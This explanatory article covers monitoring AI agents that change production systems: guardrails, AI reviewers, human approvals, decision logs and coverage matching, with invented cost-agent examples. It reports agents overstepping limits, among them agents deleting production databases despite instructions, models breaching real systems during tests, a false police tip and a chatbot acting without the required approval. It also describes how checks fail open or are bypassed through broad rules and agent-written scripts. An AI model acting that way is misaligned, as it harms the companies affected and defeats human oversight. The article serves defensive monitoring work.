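# Monitoring AI agents that act on production systems: blocked actions, reviewer latency and pending approvals

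## How an agent's action is checked before it changes a production system

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as one that lists the servers a company rents or one that restarts an application. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that gives the function's name and the values to pass to it. The software around the model then runs the function and returns the result. Some companies now let agents make tool calls on production systems, which are the live systems that customers or staff depend on.

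Many of an agent's tool calls only read data. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's tool for diagnosing and repairing faults in its Azure cloud, runs read commands immediately, without approval, while its write commands can restart a web application or modify any other Azure resource. Amazon's counterpart, AWS DevOps Agent, could only read until it gained its first write permissions on August 25, 2026, according to Takayama (2026) in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. A bad read usually wastes a little time, but a bad write can delete a database, as Replit's coding agent did in July 2025. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, trace that deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

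A safety check is anything that can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. Access permissions are separate and determine whether the agent can reach a server at all. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, permissions control which resources the agent can reach, a "run mode" controls whether it has to ask before acting, and an action must satisfy both.

The simplest safety check is a guardrail, which applies fixed rules such as a list of forbidden commands or a spending limit. Ordinary software evaluates these rules quickly and gives the same answer every time. But fixed rules work poorly when an action's safety depends on context. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder. The safety of this action depends on how the project uses those files, which software can't determine by comparing the command with a list of forbidden ones.

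An AI reviewer is a second AI model that reads the proposed action with some of its context and approves or denies it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one that works inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, and it gives reasons for its decision. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because a model optimized to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge whether the action may cross that boundary.

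The remaining safety check is a human approver. The software pauses the agent, shows the approver the proposed action and waits for an answer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the question put to the approver a "runtime permission request". They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that the answer depends on the action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how familiar the person is with the agent, and the environment the agent is running in. An approver may also know things that aren't in any transcript, such as that the finance team uses a seemingly idle database once a quarter.

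### One week of a cost-cutting agent

Suppose a company has an agent that works day and night to cut its cloud costs by shrinking or deleting idle servers and databases. The example and all its figures are invented. In one week the agent proposes 10,000 actions, or about one a minute.

One of the 10,000 actions is the deletion of a database that has received no queries for a month. The agent writes the tool call, and the software holds it while the guardrail compares it with the company's rules. Some rules allow an action outright (shrinking a server labeled "test"), and others block it outright (deleting anything that holds payment records). Over the week, rules allow 9,150 actions and block 50. If an action matches both an allowing rule and a blocking rule, the outcome depends on which is checked first. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, the blocking rules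 are checked first, and they apply even when the customer's own script has already approved the call.

No rule covers deleting the idle database, so the deletion is among the 800 actions that go to the AI reviewer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows a similar sequence. It first applies rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a model Anthropic calls a classifier. By default, the classifier would block this deletion because the agent did not create the database and the user did not name it.

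The invented company's AI reviewer approves 740 of the 800 actions it reviews and denies 15. After a denial, the agent can propose a different action, which goes through the whole process from the beginning. In Codex, the agent receives the reasons for the denial and an instruction to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user.

Five reviews end without a verdict because the AI reviewer took too long, hit an error or returned an answer that the software could not read. The company can set the check to fail open, which lets those five actions run, or to fail closed, which stops them. Claude Code fails closed. OpenAI has Codex report timeouts separately from denials and tell the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that the action is dangerous.

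The AI reviewer escalates the remaining 40 actions to a person for a decision. The action on the idle database is one of them, because nothing in the transcript shows whether a quarterly report still needs the database. Real products do not always give their AI reviewers this option. Claude Code brings back the human prompt only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. The invented company's arrangement is closer to the design in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), where escalation to a human is one of the ordinary outcomes of a check.

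A pending approval is an escalated action that nobody has decided on yet. The engineer on duty gets a message with two buttons, and during the week people approve 30 of the 40 actions and reject 4. The other 6 expire because no one answers in time, and in this company an expired action does not run. Records can easily omit expired requests. In AWS's documented interface for resolving approval requests, the field for the action taken accepts only APPROVED or REJECTED, so an unanswered request has neither value.

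If the engineer approves the deletion, the software releases the tool call, which deletes the database. The production system does not change until then. An approved call can still fail, perhaps because a colleague has already removed the server, but in this example all 9,920 permitted actions run.

| Ending | Actions in the week | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by a rule | 9,150 | Yes |
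| Blocked by a rule | 50 | No |
| Approved by the AI reviewer | 740 | Yes |
| Denied by the AI reviewer | 15 | No |
| No verdict from the AI reviewer | 5 | Depends on the setting |
| Escalated, approved by a person | 30 | Yes |
| Escalated, rejected by a person | 4 | No |
| Escalated, expired unanswered | 6 | No |

A check can also change an action and then let it through. Luo and Leon-Garcia call this "sanitize" and mention removing sensitive text or forcing a value back within limits. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets a human approver edit the details of an action before approving it.

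Rules alone decide most of the week's actions. The AI reviewer sees 8 percent of them, and people see 0.4 percent, or about six a day. A company that sent every action to a person would need someone to make a decision every minute, day and night. But a badly written rule for allowing actions can let many through before anyone looks at one.

### Approval steps in current products

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. They found that 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent is working, 16 let people limit which tools, files or networks the agent can access, and 14 let people write policies for it. They worked from public documentation. Many of the products are coding tools or general assistants, so the counts are better evidence about agents in general than about agents that run cloud infrastructure.

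Their conclusion that no deployed system relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe is already out of date. By November 2026 Anthropic had made AI review the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, and Codex users can choose the same arrangement. Rules still apply in both products, and some requests still go to the user, but an AI model alone now decides much of what the rules leave open. Anthropic warns against using the mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

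Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser and gave users no way to approve or deny its actions there. When products did not ask the user, they tended to rely on an AI reviewer that the user had little control over. In one test, the researchers set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot inferred consent from their prompt and created an email draft anyway. The setting therefore did not establish that a person had been asked, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure human approval.

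According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent in Review mode might propose restarting a slow application, warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator then approves or denies the restart. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and it is the default for the agent as a whole. However, incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, so the agent acts on incidents without asking unless the customer changes those settings. Review mode also requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can email or message colleagues without approval unless the customer adds a separate control.

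Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that most production systems have points where a human can intervene, but they count inspecting the results after the agent has acted as one of these points. Such a review can catch a mistake and perhaps reverse it, but it is not a safety check in the sense used here, because the deleted database is already gone. The cost-cutting agent follows another pattern they describe, in which the agent runs on its own until a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation, brings in a person.

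### The vocabulary of measurement

Measurement begins with the log event, a timestamped record that software writes when something happens. For a checked action, the record might include the tool call, the decision and how long the decision took.

A count is the number of events of one kind in a given period, such as the 15 denials by the AI reviewer in the example week. A rate divides a count by the number of cases where the event could have occurred, and it can vary greatly with the choice of divisor. The 15 denials are 1.9 percent of the 800 actions the AI reviewer received, but 0.15 percent of all the actions the agent proposed.

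Times are usually summarized with percentiles, because an average can look acceptable even when a few waits are very long. A percentile is the value that a given percentage of cases do not exceed. If the 95th percentile of the AI reviewer's response time is ten seconds, 95 of every 100 reviews finish within ten seconds. At 800 reviews a week, the remaining 5% amount to 40 reviews that take longer.

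The last two terms, false positive and false negative, describe a safety check's mistakes. A false positive is an acceptable action that the check stops, such as shrinking a server that really was idle. A false negative is an action that the check should have stopped but let through, such as deleting the database behind the quarterly report. Neither figure appears in the table above. The 740 approvals and 15 denials are counts of answers, and someone has to go back and examine the actions to learn how many of those answers were wrong.

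## Monitoring results and monitoring the safety checks

At the end of the example week, the company can look at outcome metrics and check metrics. Outcome metrics measure the results of the agent's work, such as money saved, tasks finished or outages caused. Check metrics measure whether a safety check is running, returning verdicts and deciding correctly. Examples include the share of reviews that end without a verdict and the share of the 740 approvals found to be mistaken on a second review.

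Outcome metrics are easier to get than check metrics. The cloud provider sends a bill regardless of whether the company monitors safety, and most companies keep some record of outages, but check metrics exist only if someone decides to record what the checks do. A company that is happy with its bill and its outage record may reasonably ask why it should collect check metrics too.

### Blocked deletions, rollbacks and other hard cases

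A count of blocked actions is a check metric, even though a block can affect outcomes. If the guardrail blocks the deletion of a database that holds payment records, nothing in the production system changes, so the block itself is not an outcome. But the company keeps paying for the database, and the agent's task may stay unfinished. Those effects appear separately, in the bill and in the count of finished tasks.

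A count of blocked actions doesn't measure outcomes, because it can't show what would have happened without the guardrail. If the guardrail stopped an agent from deleting a database, for example, it may have prevented a disaster, or the database may have been an abandoned copy that nobody would have missed.

A rollback reverses a change that has already taken effect, for example by restoring a deleted server from a saved copy. Rollbacks count as outcomes because the production system changed twice and customers may have noticed the gap. Each one is also a reason to review the checks, because a rule or reviewer allowed the original action. The verdict may still have been right, since an engineer could have approved the deletion for good reasons and a colleague could have changed the plan a day later. If the agent proposes the rollback, it is a new write action and goes through the same checks.

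When an escalated action waits for a person, the delay produces both a check metric (the hours spent waiting) and an outcome (the money the company spends on an idle server during those hours).

When it is unclear whether a metric measures the check or the outcome, it helps to imagine that the check stopped working while the agent kept behaving as before. A good check metric would soon change, but an outcome metric would change only after a bad action got through and someone noticed the damage.

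### Injury rates and refinery explosions

BP confused the two kinds of measurement. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that hazardous materials can cause. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. Better gloves and handrails can lower them for years while pipes corrode and alarms fail.

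BP mistakenly judged the risk of a rare, catastrophic outcome by the frequency of common, minor ones. A company makes a similar mistake if it takes high savings and a good task completion rate as evidence that its agent is safe.

In 2010, after the US Chemical Safety Board called for better indicators, the American Petroleum Institute published API RP 754, a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers releases of hazardous material with serious consequences, and Tier 2 covers releases with lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve opening because the pressure is too high. Tier 4 covers the upkeep of the safety arrangements, such as overdue inspections of critical equipment.

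For the cost-cutting agent, losing a customer database would be a Tier 1 event, and a mistaken deletion that an engineer reverses within minutes would be Tier 2. A blocked deletion would be Tier 3, because a safety system was triggered and worked. Tier 4 covers whether the deletion rule is switched on. The comparison is loose because a relief valve opens only when something has gone wrong in the plant, whereas the example company's guardrail blocks 50 actions a week, many of which may be harmless. The standard also assumes that problems in the lower tiers tend to come before problems in the upper ones, and how far that holds for AI agents is an open question.

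### How rare is serious harm?

The argument for separate check metrics is that serious harm is rare, so results look good in most weeks whether or not the checks work, and that a check can stop working without changing the results. If both are true, good results do not show that the check works.

Few figures are available to test the first premise, but one comes from safety testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found that its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organizations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. The rate per action would be lower because one run can contain many actions.

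This rate does not carry over to a cost-cutting agent. The models were working on exercises that required them to break into a target, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. But an agent with write access to production can do damage without breaking into anything. Even a rough count is hard to get for models at work inside AI companies. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container.

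Serious harm can happen very quickly. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage and that the company recovered its data two days later. The agent ignored instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, and an instruction that an agent can ignore is not a safety check. PocketOS could have had a perfect outage record before the deletion even without an effective safety check.

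The premise is weaker for small harms. An agent that shrinks servers too far will slow down some application every few days, and operators will soon hear complaints. Monitoring results works well for catching mistakes of this kind.

A count of known incidents can also miss harm that nobody has found yet. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later. The police had flagged the tip as spam without passing it to homicide investigators, and they learned where it came from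 only on October 7.

Similarly, Anthropic looked for the three compromises in the cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and one had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

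### What a week without harm can prove

Suppose the example company has checked carefully and is sure that none of the week's 10,000 actions did serious harm. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*.

If each action has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that *n* actions in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the rule *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

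With 10,000 actions, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The agent takes about 520,000 actions a year, so a week without harm is still compatible with up to about 156 harmful actions a year, though the true number may be zero. The week is weak evidence even against fairly high rates. If the agent caused harm once in every 10,000 actions on average, or 52 times a year, about 37 percent of weeks would still pass without harm.

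The weekly limit depends on how long the clean record lasts, not on how many actions it contains. An agent that took 100,000 actions in a harmless week would have a limit of 3 in 100,000, which again comes to three harmful actions a week. A year without harm is consistent with a rate of up to three harmful actions a year, and the company would need three such years before it could be confident that the rate was no more than one a year. By then it will probably have replaced the model behind the agent several times, and an old model's record is weak evidence about a new one.

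Even these limits are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that harmful actions occur independently. TechTarget quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing-aid company, warning that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it, in which case harmful actions would occur in clusters. If the 10,000 actions belong to 500 tasks, and a task tends to go wrong as a whole, the company has 500 independent trials rather than 10,000. The limit becomes three bad tasks a week, each of which may contain several harmful actions.

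The calculation also assumes that the company would notice any harm. If it notices only half of all harmful actions, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, or about 312 a year.

### Record savings with a rule switched off

The second premise is that a check can stop working without changing the results. Suppose the cost-cutting agent's company has the rule that blocks deleting payment records and another that lets the agent delete any backup more than 90 days old. Old backups of the payment database match both rules, and the blocking rule normally takes precedence.

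One Monday an engineer switches off the blocking rule to move some data and forgets to switch it on again. The agent now deletes the old payment backups, and no reviewer sees these deletions, because the remaining rule allows them outright. In these invented figures, the week looks like this:

| Measure | Usual week | Week with the rule off |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $20,000 | $23,000 |
| Tasks finished | 94% | 95% |
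| Outages | 0 | 0 |
| Actions blocked by rules | 50 | 38 |
| Payment-backup deletions blocked | 12 | 0 |

Judging by the first three rows, this is the agent's best week so far. Savings are at a record high because the company no longer pays to store the backups, and the agent finishes more tasks because the guardrail blocks it less often. There are no outages because nobody uses a backup until the original fails. If the company needs an old payment backup about once every two years, there is an 88 percent chance that leaving the rule off for a whole quarter would have no visible consequence.

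Only the last two rows suggest a problem, and they are not conclusive, because the agent might have proposed no deletions of payment backups that week. An operator can quickly check whether the rule is on with a seeded test, which is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. Here, the test would be an attempt to delete a dummy payment backup, which would succeed only if the rule were off.

Anthropic had a lapse of this kind in a different sort of safety check, the classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to its August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around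 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic later had a model search every message people had sent during those eleven months. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. These good results did not show whether the classifiers worked, because the classifiers were off the whole time. A graph of blocked requests on those platforms would not have shown a sudden fall, because blocking had never been on there.

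Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but that does not make the classifiers unnecessary. They are there for the rare person who wants to build a weapon, and eleven months without one among the contractors is weak evidence about the next eleven. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." The case shows that a major safeguard can be off for nearly a year without visible harm, but not how often this happens, and a filter on chat messages differs in many ways from a check on changes to production systems.

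A check can also fail while it is running. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, which are simulated tasks its models practice on. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Both premises hold for checks that guard against rare and serious harm. The conclusion still needs a qualification, because good results are some evidence that a check works. The less likely those results would be without the check, the stronger the evidence. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that its rule on payment records is on. If a quarter without trouble is certain with the rule on and 88 percent likely with it off, such a quarter should raise the company's confidence only to about 91 percent. But if the agent would overspend in 19 weeks out of 20 without a spending limit, a single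 week within budget should raise the company's confidence that the limit is on from 90 percent to more than 99.

### Cost as the first alarm

An August 2026 article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source software for running cloud systems, recommends that teams "alert on cost first, debug second," on the grounds that a sudden rise in cost almost always indicates a bug. The article draws on several months of running agents in production but gives no count of incidents to support "almost always," so this is a practitioner's judgment, though the reasoning behind it is sound.

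Cost here means what the company pays to run the agent, not the cloud bill that the agent is trying to reduce. AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At each step, the software typically sends the model the whole transcript so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, 20 steps use 210,000 tokens in total and 40 steps use 820,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the bill. An agent that gets stuck calling the same tool repeatedly therefore quickly becomes expensive. CNCF recommends an alert whenever a session costs more than some multiple of that agent's recent average. This alert can also help detect when the software is sending simple tasks to an expensive model or when transcripts are growing without limit.

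Cost data is also available from the first day, comes in a unit everyone understands, and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an action was right or wrong. It can reveal one type of safety check failure, an AI reviewer that has stopped running, because spending on the reviewer's tokens drops to zero. To notice this, the company has to record the reviewer's costs separately and set an alert for falls as well as rises.

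Most failures of safety checks have no such effect. A guardrail costs almost nothing to run, so switching one off saves almost nothing. An AI reviewer that wrongly approves everything uses about as many tokens as one that judges well. A destructive action can be a single call that costs a fraction of a cent, and the nine seconds at PocketOS left little time for any alert. CNCF says runaway loops can likewise use up a budget in seconds, before an alert goes out, so it treats alerts as the second line of defense, behind hard limits on the number of steps and tool calls.

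If a cost-cutting agent deletes a database that the company needs, the cloud bill falls just as it would if the database were not needed, so the mistake counts as a saving until someone notices that the data is missing.

CNCF's list of signals includes approval latency as well as cost, because an agent can't continue until its request is answered. CNCF also recommends a diagnostic command that reports pending approvals, among other things, and a permanent record of every tool call and governance decision. But the list has no measure of how often a check decides correctly or how many actions bypass the checks. Putting cost first makes sense for an agent that mostly reads data, because its most common problems are likely to be loops and wasted tokens. If an agent can delete things, its operators need to confirm that the deletion rule is on before they check costs.

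## Recording decisions and finding actions that were never checked

Metrics about checks come from records of individual decisions. A company that keeps only weekly totals may know that its AI reviewer denied 15 actions, but it can't look up which ones or whether the agent later made the same changes by another route. With individual records, it can also compare the decisions with the production system's log to find changes that were never checked.

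### The decision record

Suppose the engineer on duty approves the deletion of the idle database from the example week. A complete record of that decision might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Delete the database "orders-archive" |
| Agent and version | Cost agent, release 41, and the model it runs on |
| Rule or reviewer | Engineer on duty |
| Verdict | Approve |
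| Reason | Finance no longer uses it for the quarterly report |
| Time of request | Tuesday, 14:02:10 |
| Time of decision | Tuesday, 14:31:45 |
| Did the action run? | Yes, at 14:31:47 |
| Result | Database deleted |

The record needs the exact values in the tool call, because "delete a database" doesn't identify the database. If an approver edits the action, the record should contain both the version the agent proposed and the version that ran. It should also contain the version numbers of the agent's model, the reviewer's model and the rules. If denials suddenly double, the company can then check whether any of these changed that day.

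Several checks may handle the same action, as the guardrail, the AI reviewer and the engineer did here. The simplest way to preserve every decision is to record each one separately and give all the records for an action the same identifier. If the software keeps only the final decision, nobody can later work out how often engineers approve the actions that the AI reviewer escalates.

The verdict alone doesn't show whether the action ran. In log-only mode, a check records its verdicts without enforcing them, so even a denied action runs.

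### Blocked actions and broken checks

A check may deny an action because it found the action unacceptable or because it broke down and failed closed. A single verdict field doesn't show which happened.

Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes separate fields. Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many servers, and the proposal concerns gateways, which stand between agents and their tools. The field `event.action` holds what the gateway did because of the check, either "allow" or "deny." The field `event.outcome` holds whether the check itself succeeded, with the values "success," "failure" and "unknown." Leaving "unknown" aside, there are four combinations:

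| event.action | event.outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| allow | success | The check worked and permitted the action |
| deny | success | The check worked and blocked the action |
| allow | failure | The check broke and failed open |
| deny | failure | The check broke and failed closed |

The third row is the most dangerous, and a log with only an "allow" or "deny" field would hide it among the ordinary approvals.

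In one of the proposal's examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and the gateway refuses because the user behind the request has only a support role. The check's record lists the action as "deny," the outcome as "success," and the deciding rule as "default-deny," which it marks as built-in behavior. That mark lets an operator distinguish deliberate prohibitions from actions that no rule covered.

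The two meanings are easy to mix up in the same example. The gateway's audit entry for the refusal has its own outcome field, set to "failure," while the agent's record of the tool call has the status "OK." An operator who searched the audit entries for failures would think a working check was broken, and an operator who relied on the agent's record would miss the blocked deletion.

### What Claude Code and Codex record

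Claude Code can export log events to a company's own monitoring system if the company turns this on. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a `tool_decision` event records each decision about a tool call. Its `decision` field is "accept" or "reject," and its `source` field shows where the decision came from. The source is "hook" if the company's own script decided, and "config" if the decision was made without asking anyone. Four other values show that a person approved the call for now, approved it and asked not to see the prompt again, rejected it, or dismissed the prompt without answering.

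The "config" value is too broad. It includes the company's rules, the user's own rules, the session's permission mode and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe, and the event doesn't indicate which applied. The AI reviewer has no separate value, so its verdicts presumably appear as "config" too.

The same value also covers permission requests that fail, for example because the customer's software returns an invalid answer. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code reported these failures as rejections by the user. A company that upgraded could therefore have seen human rejections fall and automatic ones rise without any change in what people did.

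The values for human decisions can also be misleading. In an interactive session, a person who chooses "don't ask again" produces one event with the source "user_permanent," and later calls under the saved rule have the source "config." In non-interactive runs, those later calls also have the source "user_permanent," so one click can look like dozens of human approvals.

By default, the event leaves out the command and its target, so the company can't use it to trace a particular deletion without enabling another setting. The event has no field for the reason behind a decision.

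After a tool runs, a `tool_result` event records whether it succeeded and how long it took. This event shares an identifier with the decision event, so an operator can match each result to its decision. A rejected call never runs, so it has no `tool_result`. Anyone who counts decisions from the results alone will conclude that Claude Code accepted every call.

A user reported a bug in version 2.1.42 in which non-interactive runs, which are common for scheduled work, sent `tool_result` events but no `tool_decision` events. The user rated the impact as low because `tool_result` repeats the decision, but it does so only for accepted calls. A rejected call in such a run would have left neither event. Anthropic's documentation now lists the values that the decision source takes in non-interactive sessions, so current versions may well send `tool_decision`. An operator can check this in a few minutes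 by having a non-interactive agent attempt something that a rule forbids and then looking for the event.

Claude Code provides better information about customers' own checking scripts. It sends one event for each script at the start of a session, so a company can confirm that the script is in place. Another event counts the scripts that blocked an action separately from those that failed without blocking it. The second count corresponds to the "allow, failure" row in the table above.

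Codex can export its approval decisions, tool results and user prompts, along with the connections that its network proxy allowed or denied. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team uses these logs. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent looks up the original request, the approval decisions and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or needs further investigation. The alert comes from software separate from Codex, so it can draw attention to an action even if Codex's log is incomplete.

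### The lack of a common format

Both products export their logs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, but their field names can still differ. A company that runs Claude Code, Codex and its own agent may have to translate three sets of names before it can count denials across all of them.

OpenTelemetry's standard names for generative AI telemetry are still in development. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21. The names can still change, so a dashboard that depends on them may break after an update.

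The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from before the move lists eight standard operations, including chatting with a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool. None of them covers evaluating a safety check or asking a person for approval. Kubernetes's fields are a possible addition, as is a guardrail "span," a timed record of one step in a larger operation. One of Microsoft's OpenTelemetry libraries already has something similar. Each guardrail span in it belongs to the tool call or model request that it protects, and one call can have several.

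The OpenTelemetry conventions are less developed for human approval. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, found that they had no attribute for a person's decision and no way to link an approval to the specific action it authorized. TinyFish's explanation is that the conventions were designed for developers looking for bugs rather than auditors asking who gave permission. OpenTelemetry may have added an approval event since then, so a company should check the new repository before inventing its own. If there is still none, a custom event with the fields of the decision record will work, though it will need some renaming later.

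### Coverage and log matching

Coverage is the share of actions that were checked, out of all those that required a check. A company can't calculate it from the decision log alone, because an action that bypasses the checks usually leaves no decision record. It needs a second list of the agent's changes, from a system that the agent's software does not write to. Cloud providers keep such lists, such as AWS's CloudTrail, which records who requested a change, when, and to which resource.

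To match the logs, the company checks whether each change made with the agent's credentials has an earlier approval for the same action on the same target. Each approval should count for only one tool call. Otherwise, permission to delete a database could also cover the deletion of its restored copy a day later. A shared identifier makes the matching much more reliable. AWS returns an ID with each response and writes the same ID to CloudTrail, so the agent's software can save it in the decision record.

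In the example week, suppose CloudTrail contains 9,930 changes made with the cost-cutting agent's credentials. Of these, 9,890 match an approval in the decision log, whether by a rule, the AI reviewer or a person. That is 99.6 percent, and it leaves 40 changes unexplained. An engineer looks into them and finds three causes:

| Changes | Cause | Did a check approve them? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The server that stores decision records was down for half an hour | Yes |
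| 5 | The AI reviewer returned no verdict, and the check failed open | No |
| 5 | A script that the agent wrote last month deletes files every night | No |

The engineer recovers the 30 missing approvals from a copy on the agent's machine. Adding them to the 9,890 matches gives the 9,920 actions the checks permitted that week. Actual coverage is therefore 9,920 out of 9,930, or 99.9 percent. The calculation excludes blocked actions because they never reach CloudTrail as completed changes.

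The five changes made by the script are the most worrying, although they are only 0.05 percent of the total. A rule allowed the agent to write the script, which was harmless in itself, but no check has covered what the script deletes, and it will run again tomorrow. Unchecked actions tend to come from unusual routes rather than being a random sample of an agent's work, so a high coverage percentage is weak evidence that the remaining actions are safe.

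Production logs also have gaps. CloudTrail records the deletion of individual stored files only if the customer enables this, and it does not record commands that delete database rows. The company in the example would need to turn on file-level logging to see the script's deletions, and it would need the database's own log to see deleted rows.

### Other credentials and lost records

Matching on the agent's credentials misses changes the agent makes with someone else's credentials. Claude Code normally works this way. Anthropic states that it doesn't act under a separate service account, and its events carry the identity of the developer who started the session. If the agent uses that developer's cloud credentials to delete a server, the cloud provider's log attributes the deletion to the developer.

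The simplest fix is to give an agent its own credentials for production. The company can then look for changes made from the agent's machines with any other credentials. A Kubernetes proposal would have each request carry two identifiers, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent. This would keep the developer responsible without making the agent's actions look like the developer's own.

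Lost records, by contrast, make checked actions look unchecked. In Claude Code, a developer's personal settings can turn off log export unless the company locks that setting. Claude Code also sends logs in batches, every five seconds by default, so a crash could destroy the last few events. Each event has a sequence number, which starts at zero and increases while the program runs. If events 57 and 61 arrive but none between them do, three events are probably missing. Missing events at the end of a run are harder to notice because no later number follows them.

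An operator shouldn't assume that a lost record explains every unexplained change. In the example, lost records explained 30 of the 40 changes, but an operator who assumed they explained all 40 would have left the nightly script running.

### Broad allow rules and bypass modes

A change can also match an approval that involved no real examination. Suppose a developer creates a rule that allows any command beginning with "python," and the agent writes and runs a Python program that deletes 20 databases. The logs will show one approval for running a program and 20 deletions in production. A company that matches the logs only by time will conclude that a check approved all the deletions. Matching by action and target would expose the problem, because no record in the decision log mentions a database.

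Such rules are common. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programming languages such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. If these are all shares of active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allows almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

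Anthropic also reported that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who once stopped the prompts for a harmless command the same as someone who turns off all prompts every day. Separately, 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These percentages don't measure the share of actions that went unexamined, and they aren't specific to production systems. Many of the sessions may have involved only low-value work, such as test code on a laptop. The figures describe habits before August 14, 2026, when Anthropic made AI review the default, and Anthropic published them to support that decision. Under AI review, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

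Calls that run because a session is in bypass mode are hard to identify in the decision log. Such a call should produce an "accept" event with the source "config," just like a call that a carefully written rule allows. Claude Code sends an event when the permission mode changes, but starting a session in bypass mode is not a change. To measure coverage, a company therefore needs to record each session's starting mode, and it should not count permissions granted by bypass mode as checks.

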